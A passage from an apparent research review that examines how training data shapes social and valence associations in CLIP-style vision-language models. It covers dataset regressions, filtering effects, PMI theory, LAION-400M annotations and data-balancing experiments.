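All the dataset coefficients are significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 except that of YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs. The coefficients for architecture families are between 0.062 and 0.158, and none is significant at that threshold. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of model size adds 0.010 to d (p = 0.589), and the same increase in dataset size adds 0.062 (p = 0.037). Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset predicts bias best.

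Seven of the ten families lie between 0.314 and 0.399, so most datasets hardly differ. The result depends mainly on Conceptual 12M, the lowest family, and DFN, the highest. Conceptual 12M is the baseline, and it seems to include very few models. After the regression's adjustments, results still vary with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the average of one model's 26 results would have a standard error of about 0.09. The standard error for OpenAI's nine models relative to the baseline is 0.097, about what one would expect if only one or two models had trained on Conceptual 12M. Overlap between the predictors can also increase the standard error.

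The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the regression has no term for individual models and so treats each model's 26 results as independent evidence about its dataset. If a single training run happened to produce high values on many tests, the regression would attribute them to the dataset.

Merging datasets into families also hides differences within each family. The researchers merged related datasets because a regression on the individual ones failed to reach a stable solution. The LAION family includes LAION Aesthetics, about 900 million pairs selected because people would find the images attractive. The merged coefficient can't show whether that selection changes associations with pleasantness.

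### Better models can look more biased

Effect sizes (d) on the eight object tests rise with a model's general ability. Ghate and colleagues compared d with accuracy on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.82 for the object tests across the four modality settings. A model that recognises wasps and violins more reliably probably also separates them more clearly by pleasantness.

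The social tests don't follow this pattern. The researchers report one positive correlation, for race in the All Image setting (0.35), and two negative ones, for gender in Image as Target (−0.51) and All Text (−0.27). A dataset that produces more accurate models could therefore get a higher coefficient even if its models' associations with groups of people were no stronger. DFN fits this explanation. Its developers used a neural network trained to select good image-caption pairs, and one model trained on the selected pairs classified ImageNet pictures with 84.4% accuracy. The regression doesn't include accuracy, so it can't separate the two effects.

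The object tests probably can't explain the whole difference, though. A typical coefficient is about 0.36, averaged over 26 tests. If the whole difference came from the eight object tests, they would have to differ by 0.36 × 26/8 = 1.17. The average object effect in models trained on Conceptual 12M would then be about 0.25, compared with 1.42 for all models, which would be very low for such easy associations. If the shift were instead equal in every test, the average social effect would drop from 0.23 to about −0.13 and would no longer be in the human-like direction. Separate regressions for objects and people would show which case is closer, and anyone could fit them to the data that Ghate and colleagues released.

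A positive coefficient means a shift in the reference direction, which isn't always an increase in bias. In tests with photographs of young and old people, the average effect is negative, so such a shift would bring d closer to zero. DFN's high coefficient also doesn't show how accurately its models classify pictures of particular groups.

### A baseline without names

Conceptual 12M replaces people's names in its captions with a placeholder for "person", so a model trained only on this dataset has little opportunity to learn what people associate with a name such as "Adam". Eight of the 26 tests use names as targets: four for race, two for gender and two for age.

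If such a model scored 0 on these eight tests and other models averaged 0.4, this alone would raise every other family's coefficient by 0.4 × 8/26 = 0.12, a third of the typical value. The increase would still be an effect of the training data, but it would only show that models learn about names from captions that contain names, not that the captions in other datasets describe some groups more pleasantly than others. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the placeholder may explain the lower bias and propose it as a remedy, but they leave its full effect to later work. The ten social tests that use photographs or group terms would give a fairer comparison.

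The model families also differ in how they were trained. Google's SigLIP models, which make up the WebLI family, use a modified version of the contrastive training objective. The Merged-2B models started from a network already trained to represent images. Only OpenAI had access to its own data. Each coefficient therefore reflects both a dataset and the methods used to train on it.

### The same size, but a different source

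*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) removed some of these differences by comparing OpenAI's models with OpenCLIP models of the same architecture, also trained on 400 million pairs, but from LAION. It compared both a small and a large encoder on two collections of photographs: FairFace, which shows cropped faces, and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

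For each photograph, the model chose the closest description from a list. There were three sets of descriptions, covering crime, communion (roughly, warmth towards others) and agency (roughly, assertiveness). If a model gives a criminal label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ 0.08 = 0.5. For race, the researchers averaged the skew over all pairs of groups.

The abstract reports less gender skew and more racial skew with LAION. The paper's own results table shows nearly the reverse. Averaging its figures for crime, communion and agency gives:

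| Photographs, encoder | Gender skew, OpenAI | Gender skew, LAION | Race skew, OpenAI | Race skew, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, small | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| FairFace, large | 0.19 | 1.12 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| PATA, small | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| PATA, large | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Models trained on LAION show higher gender skew in three of the four comparisons and lower race skew in three. The paper's section on data sources also describes the LAION models as more gender-biased, so the abstract appears to have the directions reversed.

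The crime results dominate these averages because a ratio of two small rates can be very large. If a model labels 1% of one group and 4% of another as criminal, the skew is 3. Without the crime results, gender skew is higher with LAION in all four comparisons, though by only 0.01 in one, and race skew is still lower with LAION in three. The models differed more clearly in how often they chose negative descriptions of communion. On FairFace, the small OpenAI model chose them for 62% of portraits and the small LAION model for 16%. For the large models, the figures were 55% and 20%.

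The source of the data seems to matter even when the architecture and the number of pairs are the same. But each cell of the comparison contains only one model, and different teams trained the two sets of models. Skew also doesn't measure which group gets the worse label, so these results can't show whether either source brings models' associations closer to the direction of human ones.

### Does a larger dataset help?

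*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022), an early study, concluded that larger training datasets decrease bias. It had nine models rank FairFace photographs for queries such as "a photo of a good person", and measured how unevenly men and women appeared among the top 1,000. The average imbalance was 0.204 for four models trained on 400 million image-text pairs, 0.238 for four trained on 15 million, and 0.292 for one trained on 5.6 million.

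However, each of those sizes came from a different source, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of content. The training method mattered too. One large model, trained on 15 million pairs with an additional image-only objective, scored 0.206, almost the same as OpenAI's model with the same encoder (0.202).

Ghate and colleagues write that their result for dataset size contradicts this finding. The two studies measured different things, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. Berg and colleagues measured gender imbalance in the photographs retrieved by a text query, whereas Ghate and colleagues' regression covers all 26 tests and counts every shift in the human direction as an increase. The most similar part of the later study is gender in the Image as Target setting, where more accurate models favoured women less. This is at least compatible with a smaller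 gender imbalance. Berg and colleagues had considered using the association test but rejected it because its effect size changed too much with the architecture, the photographs and small changes in wording.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared OpenCLIP models trained on LAION's 400 million pairs with models of the same architecture trained on its 2 billion English pairs. The models sorted 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts into eight categories: "human being", four non-human labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of men labelled "criminal" changed enormously:

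| Architecture | Black men, 400 million to 2 billion | White men, 400 million to 2 billion | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89% to 49% | 63% to 27% | 26 to 23 |
| ViT-B/32 | 99% to 80% | 89% to 33% | 10 to 46 |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 12% to 77% | 8% to 61% | 4 to 16 |

The paper emphasises the rise in the largest architecture and the fall in the smaller two. But the gap between Black and White men also widened in ViT-B/32, where the rates for both groups fell. In the largest architecture, the rise in "criminal" for Black men came with a fall of 65 percentage points in "suspicious person", so most of the change was a move from one insulting label to another. The share labelled "human being" hardly changed for Black men but fell by 15 points for Black women and 56 for White women.

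Other things also changed along with the amount of data. The LAION team discarded image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.30 from the smaller dataset, but lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the larger one. The number of training rounds and the batch size may have differed as well. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, prompts or architectures could easily reverse the results. They still argue that the harm from scaling was hard to avoid with standard choices, but the rate fell for their two smaller architectures.

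Al Sahili and colleagues made the same comparison between the two LAION datasets and also reported that bias increased. In their table, race skew rose in three of four cases, while gender skew rose in two and fell in two.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of dataset size in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained the same three architectures on each dataset, repeating the smaller sets so that every model processed 100 billion examples. The models matched random images with "male" rather than "female" 83% to 88% of the time, with no consistent trend as the dataset grew. Associations between gender and occupation did not weaken with more data either.

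The number of distinct examples therefore seems to have little effect on these gender biases above a billion pairs. If the larger LAION dataset did change its models' associations, the cause is more likely to be differences in filtering or training than size alone. However, Wang and colleagues did not test valence, and their results provide little evidence about datasets as small as those in the earlier study of nine models.

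### How filters can change associations

Ghate and colleagues blame filters designed to improve accuracy, especially neural-network filters. Their coefficients only partly support this. DFN and DataComp are both selections from CommonPool, but DFN's coefficient is 0.21 higher than CommonPool's and DataComp's is 0.04 lower. The CommonPool family also includes filtered versions, so it isn't a fully unfiltered control.

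CLIP-filtering, which uses an existing CLIP model to discard poorly matched pairs, could still strengthen associations. For example, if the model places pictures of women slightly closer to the word "lovely" than pictures of men, a similarity threshold of 0.243 might keep a woman's portrait captioned "a lovely smile" that scores 0.25 and discard a man's portrait with the same caption that scores 0.24. The filtered data would then link women with "lovely" more strongly than the original web pages did. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) acknowledges this risk for a method in which a model filters data for its own training, and mixes in other data to counter it.

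In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined what such a filter removes. They applied one of OpenAI's models to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and kept the top 30%, as DataComp did. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language.

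Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, software identified 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The filter excluded older women more often than older men, but it excluded boys and very young men more often than girls and women of the same age. Pass rates were lowest for images that the researchers' method grouped with Asian faces, followed by White, Latino and then Black faces, which had the highest rate, so the filter did not simply favour the majority.

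The filter also favoured some stereotyped word combinations. Captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they mentioned men. Such selection could strengthen a model's associations, but Hong and colleagues didn't study pleasantness or train a model on the filtered data. The differences may partly reflect where the images came from, since some websites have better descriptions than others.

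Wang and colleagues trained models on two filtered sets of 5 billion English pairs and on an unfiltered English set of the same size. The models trained on filtered data did worse on tests of cultural diversity and fairness, although CLIP-filtering improved results on standard Western benchmarks. The gender results in *SigLIP 2* suggest that a filter designed to reduce bias can do so, but the developers changed several other parts of the training at the same time.

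The dataset families are also less independent because LAION and DataComp both used OpenAI's models to select their image-text pairs. This may well have contributed to the similar coefficients of the three families, which lie between 0.333 and 0.360.

### Changing the data on purpose

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models on a billion WebLI pairs each. They trained some on the original data and others on pairs selected so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with occupation. They used the same architectures for both and ran each setup with three random starting points.

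The effect was measured as how much more strongly each model linked an occupation with photographs of one gender than of the other. Training on balanced data reduced this difference. Training longer on the original data increased it, probably because the models had more time to learn the correlations.

The researchers also switched some models from one version of the data to the other during training. The association between gender and occupation changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whichever version came first. The general tendency to label images "man" rather than "woman" depended much more on the data used last, even if that made up only a tenth of the training. Both patterns are evidence that the training data influences the model.

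Removing a correlation from the data may not be enough, because a model can also learn it indirectly. For example, cockpits look like machines, and other images may connect machines with men, so a model could still associate pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to remove correlations between gender and many related concepts. This reduced the general preference for "man", but occupational associations improved less, probably because the data selection could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

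The experiment shows that correlations in the training data can cause associations in a CLIP-style model, at least for gender and occupation. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment for pleasantness, changing how often pleasant words accompany pictures of different groups.

### What models have in common

Even a perfect comparison of existing datasets could explain only the differences between models. If captions all over the web describe flowers more pleasantly than insects, every model can learn this association. The regression would then give every dataset a coefficient near zero, even though the association came entirely from the data. The coefficients would also be near zero if the association came from the colours of the pictures and the captions were irrelevant.

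This matters because the 78.86% agreement rate depends largely on what the models share. Comparing existing models can show, at most, that the choice of dataset and the training methods that come with it change the strength and sometimes the direction of associations. It can't identify which captions or images are responsible. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) calls it a near-universal conclusion that CLIP learns its biases from stereotypes in web data. To test that for a particular association, researchers have to count how often it occurs in the data.

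## Can the associations be predicted from counts in the training data?

Counts in the training data predict a large part of a CLIP-style model's associations between gender and social roles. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the pictures captioned with words such as "sailor" showed women. The shares for each word explained 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly a model trained on the same dataset linked the words with women rather than men. There seems to be no comparable result for pleasantness, only figures on the tone of captions. The mathematics of contrastive training explains why counts should matter and roughly how much.

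### Why training rewards relative frequency

During training, the model has to pick the caption of a picture x from N captions. The wrong ones belong to pictures drawn at random, so a common caption often turns up among them. Let p(y) be the frequency of caption y in the whole dataset, and p(y | x) its frequency with pictures like x. The ratio of the two is

r(x, y) = p(y | x) ÷ p(y)

and its natural logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of x and y. PMI is positive if the caption occurs with x more often than elsewhere, and negative if it occurs less often.

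Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, give a full proof that the best possible scores equal PMI plus a constant. It has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given caption is the right one is its r divided by the sum of r over all N captions.
2. The model computes a score s for each caption, which is the cosine similarity multiplied by a scale factor. It then assigns the caption the probability eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all N captions.
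3. The training penalty is lowest when these two probabilities are equal for every caption. That requires s = PMI + c, where c can differ between pictures but not between captions.
4. Training also works in the other direction, from one caption to N pictures. There the extra term can differ between captions but not between pictures. Both conditions hold only if the term is the same constant C everywhere.

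The ideal model therefore satisfies

scale × cos(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + C

The proof also covers the SigLIP models' modified training objective. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) derives the same optimum for CLIP.

An invented example shows why relative frequency matters rather than raw frequency. Suppose 3% of tulip pictures have the caption "lovely", compared with 1% of all pictures, while 30% of both have the caption "photo". If a tulip picture is shown with these two captions, one its own and the other from a random picture, its own is "lovely" three times out of four. "Photo" is ten times as common as "lovely" with tulips, but thirty times as common among the wrong captions. The PMI with tulips is 0 for "photo" and log 3, or 1.10, for "lovely".

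### What the ideal model would show in an association test

An embedding association test takes differences twice, once between the two attribute sets and once between the two target sets, so the constant C cancels. With one picture in each target set (X and Y) and one text in each attribute set (A and B), the ideal model gives

scale × numerator of d = PMI(X, A) − PMI(X, B) − PMI(Y, A) + PMI(Y, B)

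The right-hand side is the logarithm of an odds ratio. If pleasant captions outnumber unpleasant ones by 6 to 1 for flowers and by 2 to 1 for insects, the odds ratio is 3 and its logarithm is 1.10. In the two settings that combine images and text, the sign of d would then depend only on the training data, and the scale factor cancels out of d.

The same formula shows which filters could change an association. Gupta and colleagues consider filters that apply separate rules to pictures and captions, for example by removing blurry pictures and captions in other languages. Such a filter changes a pair's PMI only by one term that depends on the picture and another that depends on the caption. Both terms cancel in an association test, so the ideal model would give the same numerator for the same test items with or without the filter. This may be one reason why most dataset families had such similar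 coefficients in the regression across the 131 models. CLIP-filtering scores each picture together with its caption, so it can change associations even in an ideal model.

Girrbach and colleagues' counts for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" and "fraud", give a sense of scale. For each group of people, they compared its share of the pictures captioned with these words with its share of all pictures of people in LAION-400M. The last column shows how much closer to crime captions the ideal model would place each group than White people, at the scale factor of about 100 that CLIP models usually reach:

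| Perceived group | Crime words, relative to expectation | PMI | Predicted cosine gap from White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 | 0.014 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 | 0.007 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 | 0 |
| White | −22% | −0.25 | |

For example, the ratio is 1.51 for Black people and 0.78 for White people. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.41 and −0.25, a difference of 0.66. Dividing by 100 gives a cosine gap of about 0.007.

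A zero-shot classifier that uses the model's own probabilities multiplies the cosine gap of 0.007 by 100 again. The odds of a crime label over a neutral one would then be 1.9 times (e⁰·⁶⁶) as high for a picture of a Black person as for one of a White person. A CLIP-style model that has learned a substantial association from its data should therefore show only small cosine gaps.

These predictions are rough because the theorem applies to single pictures and whole captions, while the counts cover large groups of both. The logarithm of an average ratio differs from the average of the logarithms. The embedding of the bare word "thief" also may not equal the average embedding of all captions that contain it.

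### How real models differ from the ideal

Most picture-caption pairs in a web dataset occur only once. If all 400 million pairs were unique, each true pair would have a PMI of log 400,000,000, or 19.8, and every other combination would have a PMI of minus infinity. A model that reproduced these values would have memorised its training data. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) uses this kind of argument to question whether good representations capture PMI at all. It adds that closer approximations of mutual information don't seem to improve representations, and that some methods with no obvious connection to PMI work better.

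That objection is mainly about why embeddings are useful, and many of its examples are models trained on altered copies of the same picture. It still exposes a gap in the theory. A CLIP-style model has to generalise from similar pictures and captions, but the theorem doesn't determine which ones the model will treat as similar. Category counts can predict the model's associations only if the model groups pictures and captions roughly as the researcher does.

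The size of the embeddings is another limit. Gupta and colleagues point out that a few hundred numbers per item can't reproduce every entry in a table of millions of pictures and captions, so the model can only approximate PMI. It has to reuse features, and a caption about pilots will share some of them with captions about machines. Uesaka and colleagues add that training may also stop short of the best solution.

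Raw frequency also matters, because a model needs examples to learn what something looks like. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) links performance directly to frequency in the training data, and notes that CLIP models need exponentially more data for each equal gain in performance. A rare name and a common one may therefore have different associations in a real model even if their PMI is the same.

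Despite these limits, PMI predicts some behavior of real models well. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often 21,718 words occurred together in the captions of LAION-400M. They generated pictures for 200,000 word pairs, each containing an object to be recognised and something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised the object more often when the two words had a high PMI. The correlation was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. A correlation this high must describe averages over many pictures, because the model either recognises the object in a single picture or doesn't.

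Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs. Accuracy again correlated with the PMI between the main object and the pasted one, with a coefficient of 0.75. Since the main object stayed the same, its own frequency can't explain the difference. Larger models reduced the accuracy gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. These experiments test object recognition, and they count pairs of words in captions instead of pairs of pictures and words. Still, they show that relative frequency has a measurable effect on a CLIP-style model.

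### Pictures compared with pictures

The theorem covers only similarities between pictures and texts, so it doesn't apply directly to the All Image and All Text settings. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that similarities within one modality are unconstrained. If two texts are each a distance r from the same picture, the distance between the texts can be anything from 0 to 2r. *IsoCLIP* (2026) likewise finds nothing in the training objective that pulls similar pictures together.

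Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this argument considers only one point of reference. In two dimensions, a picture at an angle of 60° from the word "cat" could lie on either side of it, and the picture's angle to a second word shows which side. In the same way, the cosines between a picture and 512 texts determine its position in a 512-dimensional space, provided that no text's embedding is a linear combination of the others. The pictures' positions then determine the similarities between them.

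Herzog and Wang also compared models trained with and without an objective for pictures alone, and found nearly the same distributions of similarities. At finding pictures of the same animal in a collection of cats and dogs, CLIP scored 87.1, and two models trained only on pictures scored 81.8 and 84.3. They attribute the imperfect scores to the task, since a picture of a cat on a sofa may reasonably count as similar to one of a dog on a sofa.

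Herzog and Wang's argument is convincing for exact similarities, although small errors in the cosines could become large errors in position if the texts point in nearly the same direction. The argument implies that caption counts can influence an image-only test indirectly. If captions of tulips and lakes both use words like "beautiful", the pictures will move towards the same texts and so towards each other. But a count of pleasant words in captions of tulips would predict the similarity between pictures of tulips and lakes less directly than it predicts the similarity between a tulip and the word "beautiful".

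### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

To count how often a word accompanies a group, researchers need to know who is in the pictures, and captions often don't say. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual stereotypes in both a model and a training dataset. When they used CLIP to search a collection of faces for "terrorist", it returned mostly Middle Eastern men. They report that the harmful stereotypes they traced were also present in the training dataset. This match covers only selected examples, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction across many words would be.

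Girrbach and colleagues labelled all 376 million pairs (91% of the dataset) that they could still download in September 2022. A detection program first drew boxes around people. After removing boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, the researchers had almost 200 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked the boxes in 200 pictures and found 82.5% fully correct. In 10% of the pictures, the program had put a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

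For gender, three chat models with image input sorted 3 million of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, and the three models had agreed on nearly all of them. They used 80% of these to train a SigLIP model, which then labelled the full dataset. It matched the chosen labels on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, and existing human labels on 95% and 90% of two other collections. For race and ethnicity, the researchers used a similar method with seven categories, starting from pictures whose captions contained related words, such as names of countries. The resulting model matched the labels on 87.4% of the held-back boxes.

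Two people then labelled 648 pictures independently of the program. Neither person ever chose male where the program chose female, or the reverse. For race, agreement between the people and the program was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other at 0.65, so the program is about as good as a second person, but the race categories themselves are uncertain. All the labels describe how someone looks to a viewer, and that person might choose a different label.

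The labelling program is itself a CLIP-style model, which could be a problem. If it labelled a blurred figure in a nurse's uniform as female because of the uniform, the counts would contain the kind of bias they are supposed to explain, and would predict CLIP's associations too well. The researchers did see it use clothing as a clue in pictures that people labelled "unclear". The check against human labels makes a large distortion unlikely for clear pictures, but repeating the analysis with only pictures where the face is visible would test this directly.

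### How well the counts predict gender associations

For the main comparison, Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 social categories from a study of gender in online images. These included occupations and roles such as "client" and "homeowner". They also used 356 words from Hamidieh and colleagues' list of words linked to social bias. Every word had to occur at least 100 times in the captions.

The data measure for each word is the share of its pictures that show women, counting only pictures that show just women or just men. The model measure is the score on the single-category association test, with the word as the target and pictures of women and men as the attributes.

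Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two measures and reported R², the share of the variation between words that the line explains. For one small CLIP model and the 2,261 categories, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures represented women and men, and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself. The same pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for Hamidieh and colleagues' list. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to general words, such as adjectives, that often describe things other than people.

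They also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produce at least 100 pictures for each word, and compared the share of women in the output with the share in LAION-400M. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. These results aren't fully independent of those for CLIP, because both versions use a CLIP text encoder. The generators had trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B dataset, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted their output just as well. Stereotypes about occupations are probably similar across web datasets, so a good prediction doesn't prove that a model learned an association from these particular captions. The evidence would be stronger if the counts predicted the associations of models trained on LAION-400M better than those of models trained on unrelated data.

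The theory suggests that the logarithm of the odds is a better data measure than the share of women, because the ideal cosine gap depends on it. A rise from 50% to 60% women should increase the gap by 0.0041, and a rise from 89% to 99% should increase it by 0.025. A plot of the gap against the share of women should therefore get steeper at both ends. Girrbach and colleagues found curved patterns, and fitting a curve raised R² by one to three percentage points. A regression on the logarithm of the odds would show whether this is the curve the theory predicts.

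The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people the program did not label as White. The annotations don't include age. The study therefore doesn't directly explain the results of the race and age tests, and it doesn't cover valence, even for gender.

### Indirect co-occurrence and amplification

Counts in the training data leave between 29% and 43% of the variation in the model's associations unexplained. Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect co-occurrence, nonlinear effects and amplification by the model as possible causes. Some of the unexplained variation may also be noise. If a word has 100 usable pictures and half of them show women, the estimated share of women has a standard error of five percentage points. The model's measured association also depends on which pictures are chosen.

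In indirect co-occurrence, a word becomes associated with a group because both occur with a third thing. The researchers had a chat model describe every detected person, then searched the descriptions for topics with a high PMI for each combination of gender and race. "Flowers" and "beauty pageants" were among the topics most typical of White women, "weapons" and "military" among those of Middle Eastern men, and "poverty" and "hunger" among those of Black women. A CLIP-style model that places flowers near pleasant words could also place White women nearer to those words, even if no caption called a White woman pleasant. Counting words in captions of people would not detect this indirect effect on valence.

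Amplification means that an association is stronger in the model than in the data. R² can't show this, because a model that doubled every association would fit a straight line just as well as one that copied them exactly. R² is also unaffected by any bias that is the same for every word, such as a general preference for men. Detecting amplification requires comparing the cosines with the data on a common scale. If women appear in 90% of a word's pictures and the dataset is otherwise balanced, the ideal gap in cosine is log 9 ÷ 100, or 0.022. A measured gap of 0.04 would suggest amplification. Girrbach and colleagues rescaled the model's associations, so their plots can't be used for this comparison.

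Men make up about 42% of the boxes in LAION-400M and women 35%, and Girrbach and colleagues say that this explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. In an ideal model, this imbalance would not create a general preference for men, because captions about men would be more common among both the right and the wrong answers, and the two effects would cancel. A real model may still be sensitive to raw numbers, or men may be more closely linked than women with the things in otherwise neutral pictures.

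### The tone of captions

Captions of pictures of women are, on average, more positive than captions of pictures of men. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a program that estimates sentiment mainly from a list of rated words, and left out neutral captions. Of the remaining captions, 21% of those for women and 33% of those for men were negative. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.12 for women and 0.06 for men. Sentiment classifiers trained on examples gave broadly similar results.

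These shares can be put into the formula for the ideal model. The positive and negative shares are 0.79 and 0.21 for women and 0.67 and 0.33 for men, so the odds of a positive caption are 3.76 for women and 2.03 for men. The odds ratio is 1.85 and its logarithm is 0.62, so the ideal model would place women closer than men to positive captions by about 0.006. This gap is almost the same size as the one predicted between Black and White people for crime words, and it is in the same direction as the average gender result in the 131 models.

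The difference in tone only partly explains that result. The sentiment of a whole caption isn't the same as the valence of the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words in the test, and nobody seems to have checked whether the difference in tone predicts the size of the association across datasets. Part of the difference probably comes from subject matter, since crime words appeared with men 57% more often than expected. This may not matter for a CLIP-style model, which would associate men with unpleasant texts whether the captions criticised them or only reported on crime.

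The results for race are less clear. Captions of people perceived as Middle Eastern were most often negative (40%) and had the lowest average score (0.03), while those of White and Southeast Asian people averaged about 0.11. The other groups differed less. On this evidence, the association of White people with pleasantness should be strongest when the comparison group is Middle Eastern people, but the race tests on the 131 models didn't include that group.

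### Changing the data

Counts can predict an association without causing it, so experiments that change the data are more informative. Besides the smaller models already described, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, one with balanced data and one without. Their balancing method gives every pair a weight and uses it to decide whether to keep the pair. In their main experiments, it dropped only about 10% of the data.

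The weights have to depend on combinations of gender and occupation. In an ideal model, removing pictures of men until both genders were equally common would leave the link between men and pilots unchanged, for the same reason that filtering out blurry pictures would.

To test the two models, the researchers showed each one a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. They measured how much more often the model chose one gender, in percentage points, and reported the largest value for any occupation:

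| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing reduced the largest bias by 12% to 28%. It made no significant difference to how well the smaller models recognised gender, so a general inability to recognise gender doesn't explain the improvement in those models. The larger balanced model did slightly better on standard tests of classification and retrieval.

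Balancing the data gives a reduction of only 12% to 28%, although direct counts explain more than half of the variation between words in LAION-400M. The two results measure different things, and the table shows only the worst occupation, which the balancing may have handled badly. Automatic labels also miss some people and occupations. Indirect links probably contribute to the difference too. For example, pilots may be linked to machines, and machines to men. Balancing leaves many of these links in place, while a count for "pilot" also predicts what the model learns through them.

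*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) later added data instead of removing it, using counterfactual augmentation, which supplies extra training examples with the gender changed. This reduced the gender gap by 6% on VisoGender, a test in which models match pronouns with photographs of people at work. A variant that selected the most stereotyped examples reduced the gap by 3% with a third of the data. The image encoder was more biased than the text encoder in CLIP, but the reverse was true in another model, PaliGemma 2. Changing only the captions may therefore be the wrong way to correct some associations.

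An experiment on valence would have to deal with far more indirect links, since almost anything in a picture can be pleasant or unpleasant.

### Tracing an association to single documents

For older word embeddings, researchers have also identified the individual texts behind an association. In 2019 Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues published a method that estimates how a WEAT effect size would change if one document were removed from the training text, without retraining the model. They applied it to GloVe embeddings of Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. When they removed the documents with the largest estimated influence and retrained the embeddings, the effect sizes changed much as estimated.

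The influence of a single document is relatively easy to isolate in GloVe, because GloVe learns from one table of co-occurrence counts and removing a document only lowers some of the entries. Isolating the influence of one caption is much harder in a CLIP-style model, because every image-caption pair adjusts parameters that all the other pairs also use. Researchers could instead remove whole groups of pairs, such as all pictures of people whose captions contain crime words, and train the model again. This would require a full training run for each group, but it would directly measure the contribution of those captions.

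## Do the data, the models and people really agree with one another?

The data, the models and people agree in part. Statistics of ordinary text predict the direction of many human associations, and CLIP-style models reproduce many of people's judgements about faces. But nobody appears to have measured pleasantness in people, in captions and in CLIP-style models for the same groups. The results for photographs of old people suggest that the three don't always match.

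### Three links

If models copy human associations from their data, three links should hold, and each needs its own evidence:

- **People and data:** human results on many topics, compared with text or captions on the same topics, ideally by writers similar to the people tested.
- **Data and model:** counts from the model's own training data, and ideally a second model trained on altered data.
- **Model and people:** results for both on the same pictures or words.

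The links constrain one another. Suppose that people, captions and a model each favour either the young or the old, and that people favour the young:

| People | Captions | Model | Links that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | young | young | all three |
| young | young | old | people and data |
| young | old | old | data and model |
| young | old | young | model and people |

The agreement rate compares only the model with people, so it can't distinguish faithful copying (the top row) from coincidence (the bottom row). When a model disagrees with people, the data must agree with exactly one of them, if all three directions are measured correctly.

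We also can't infer much about the other links from the strength of one. If people's results correlate at 0.7 with the data, and the data at 0.7 with the model, the correlation between model and people could be anything from −0.02 to 1. It is certain to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and here the total is 0.98.

### Does text match people?

Most of the evidence on people and data concerns text without pictures. Caliskan and colleagues compared GloVe word embeddings with eight published IATs, which they chose because they covered general attitudes and came with usable word lists:

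| Targets | Attributes | d in people | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
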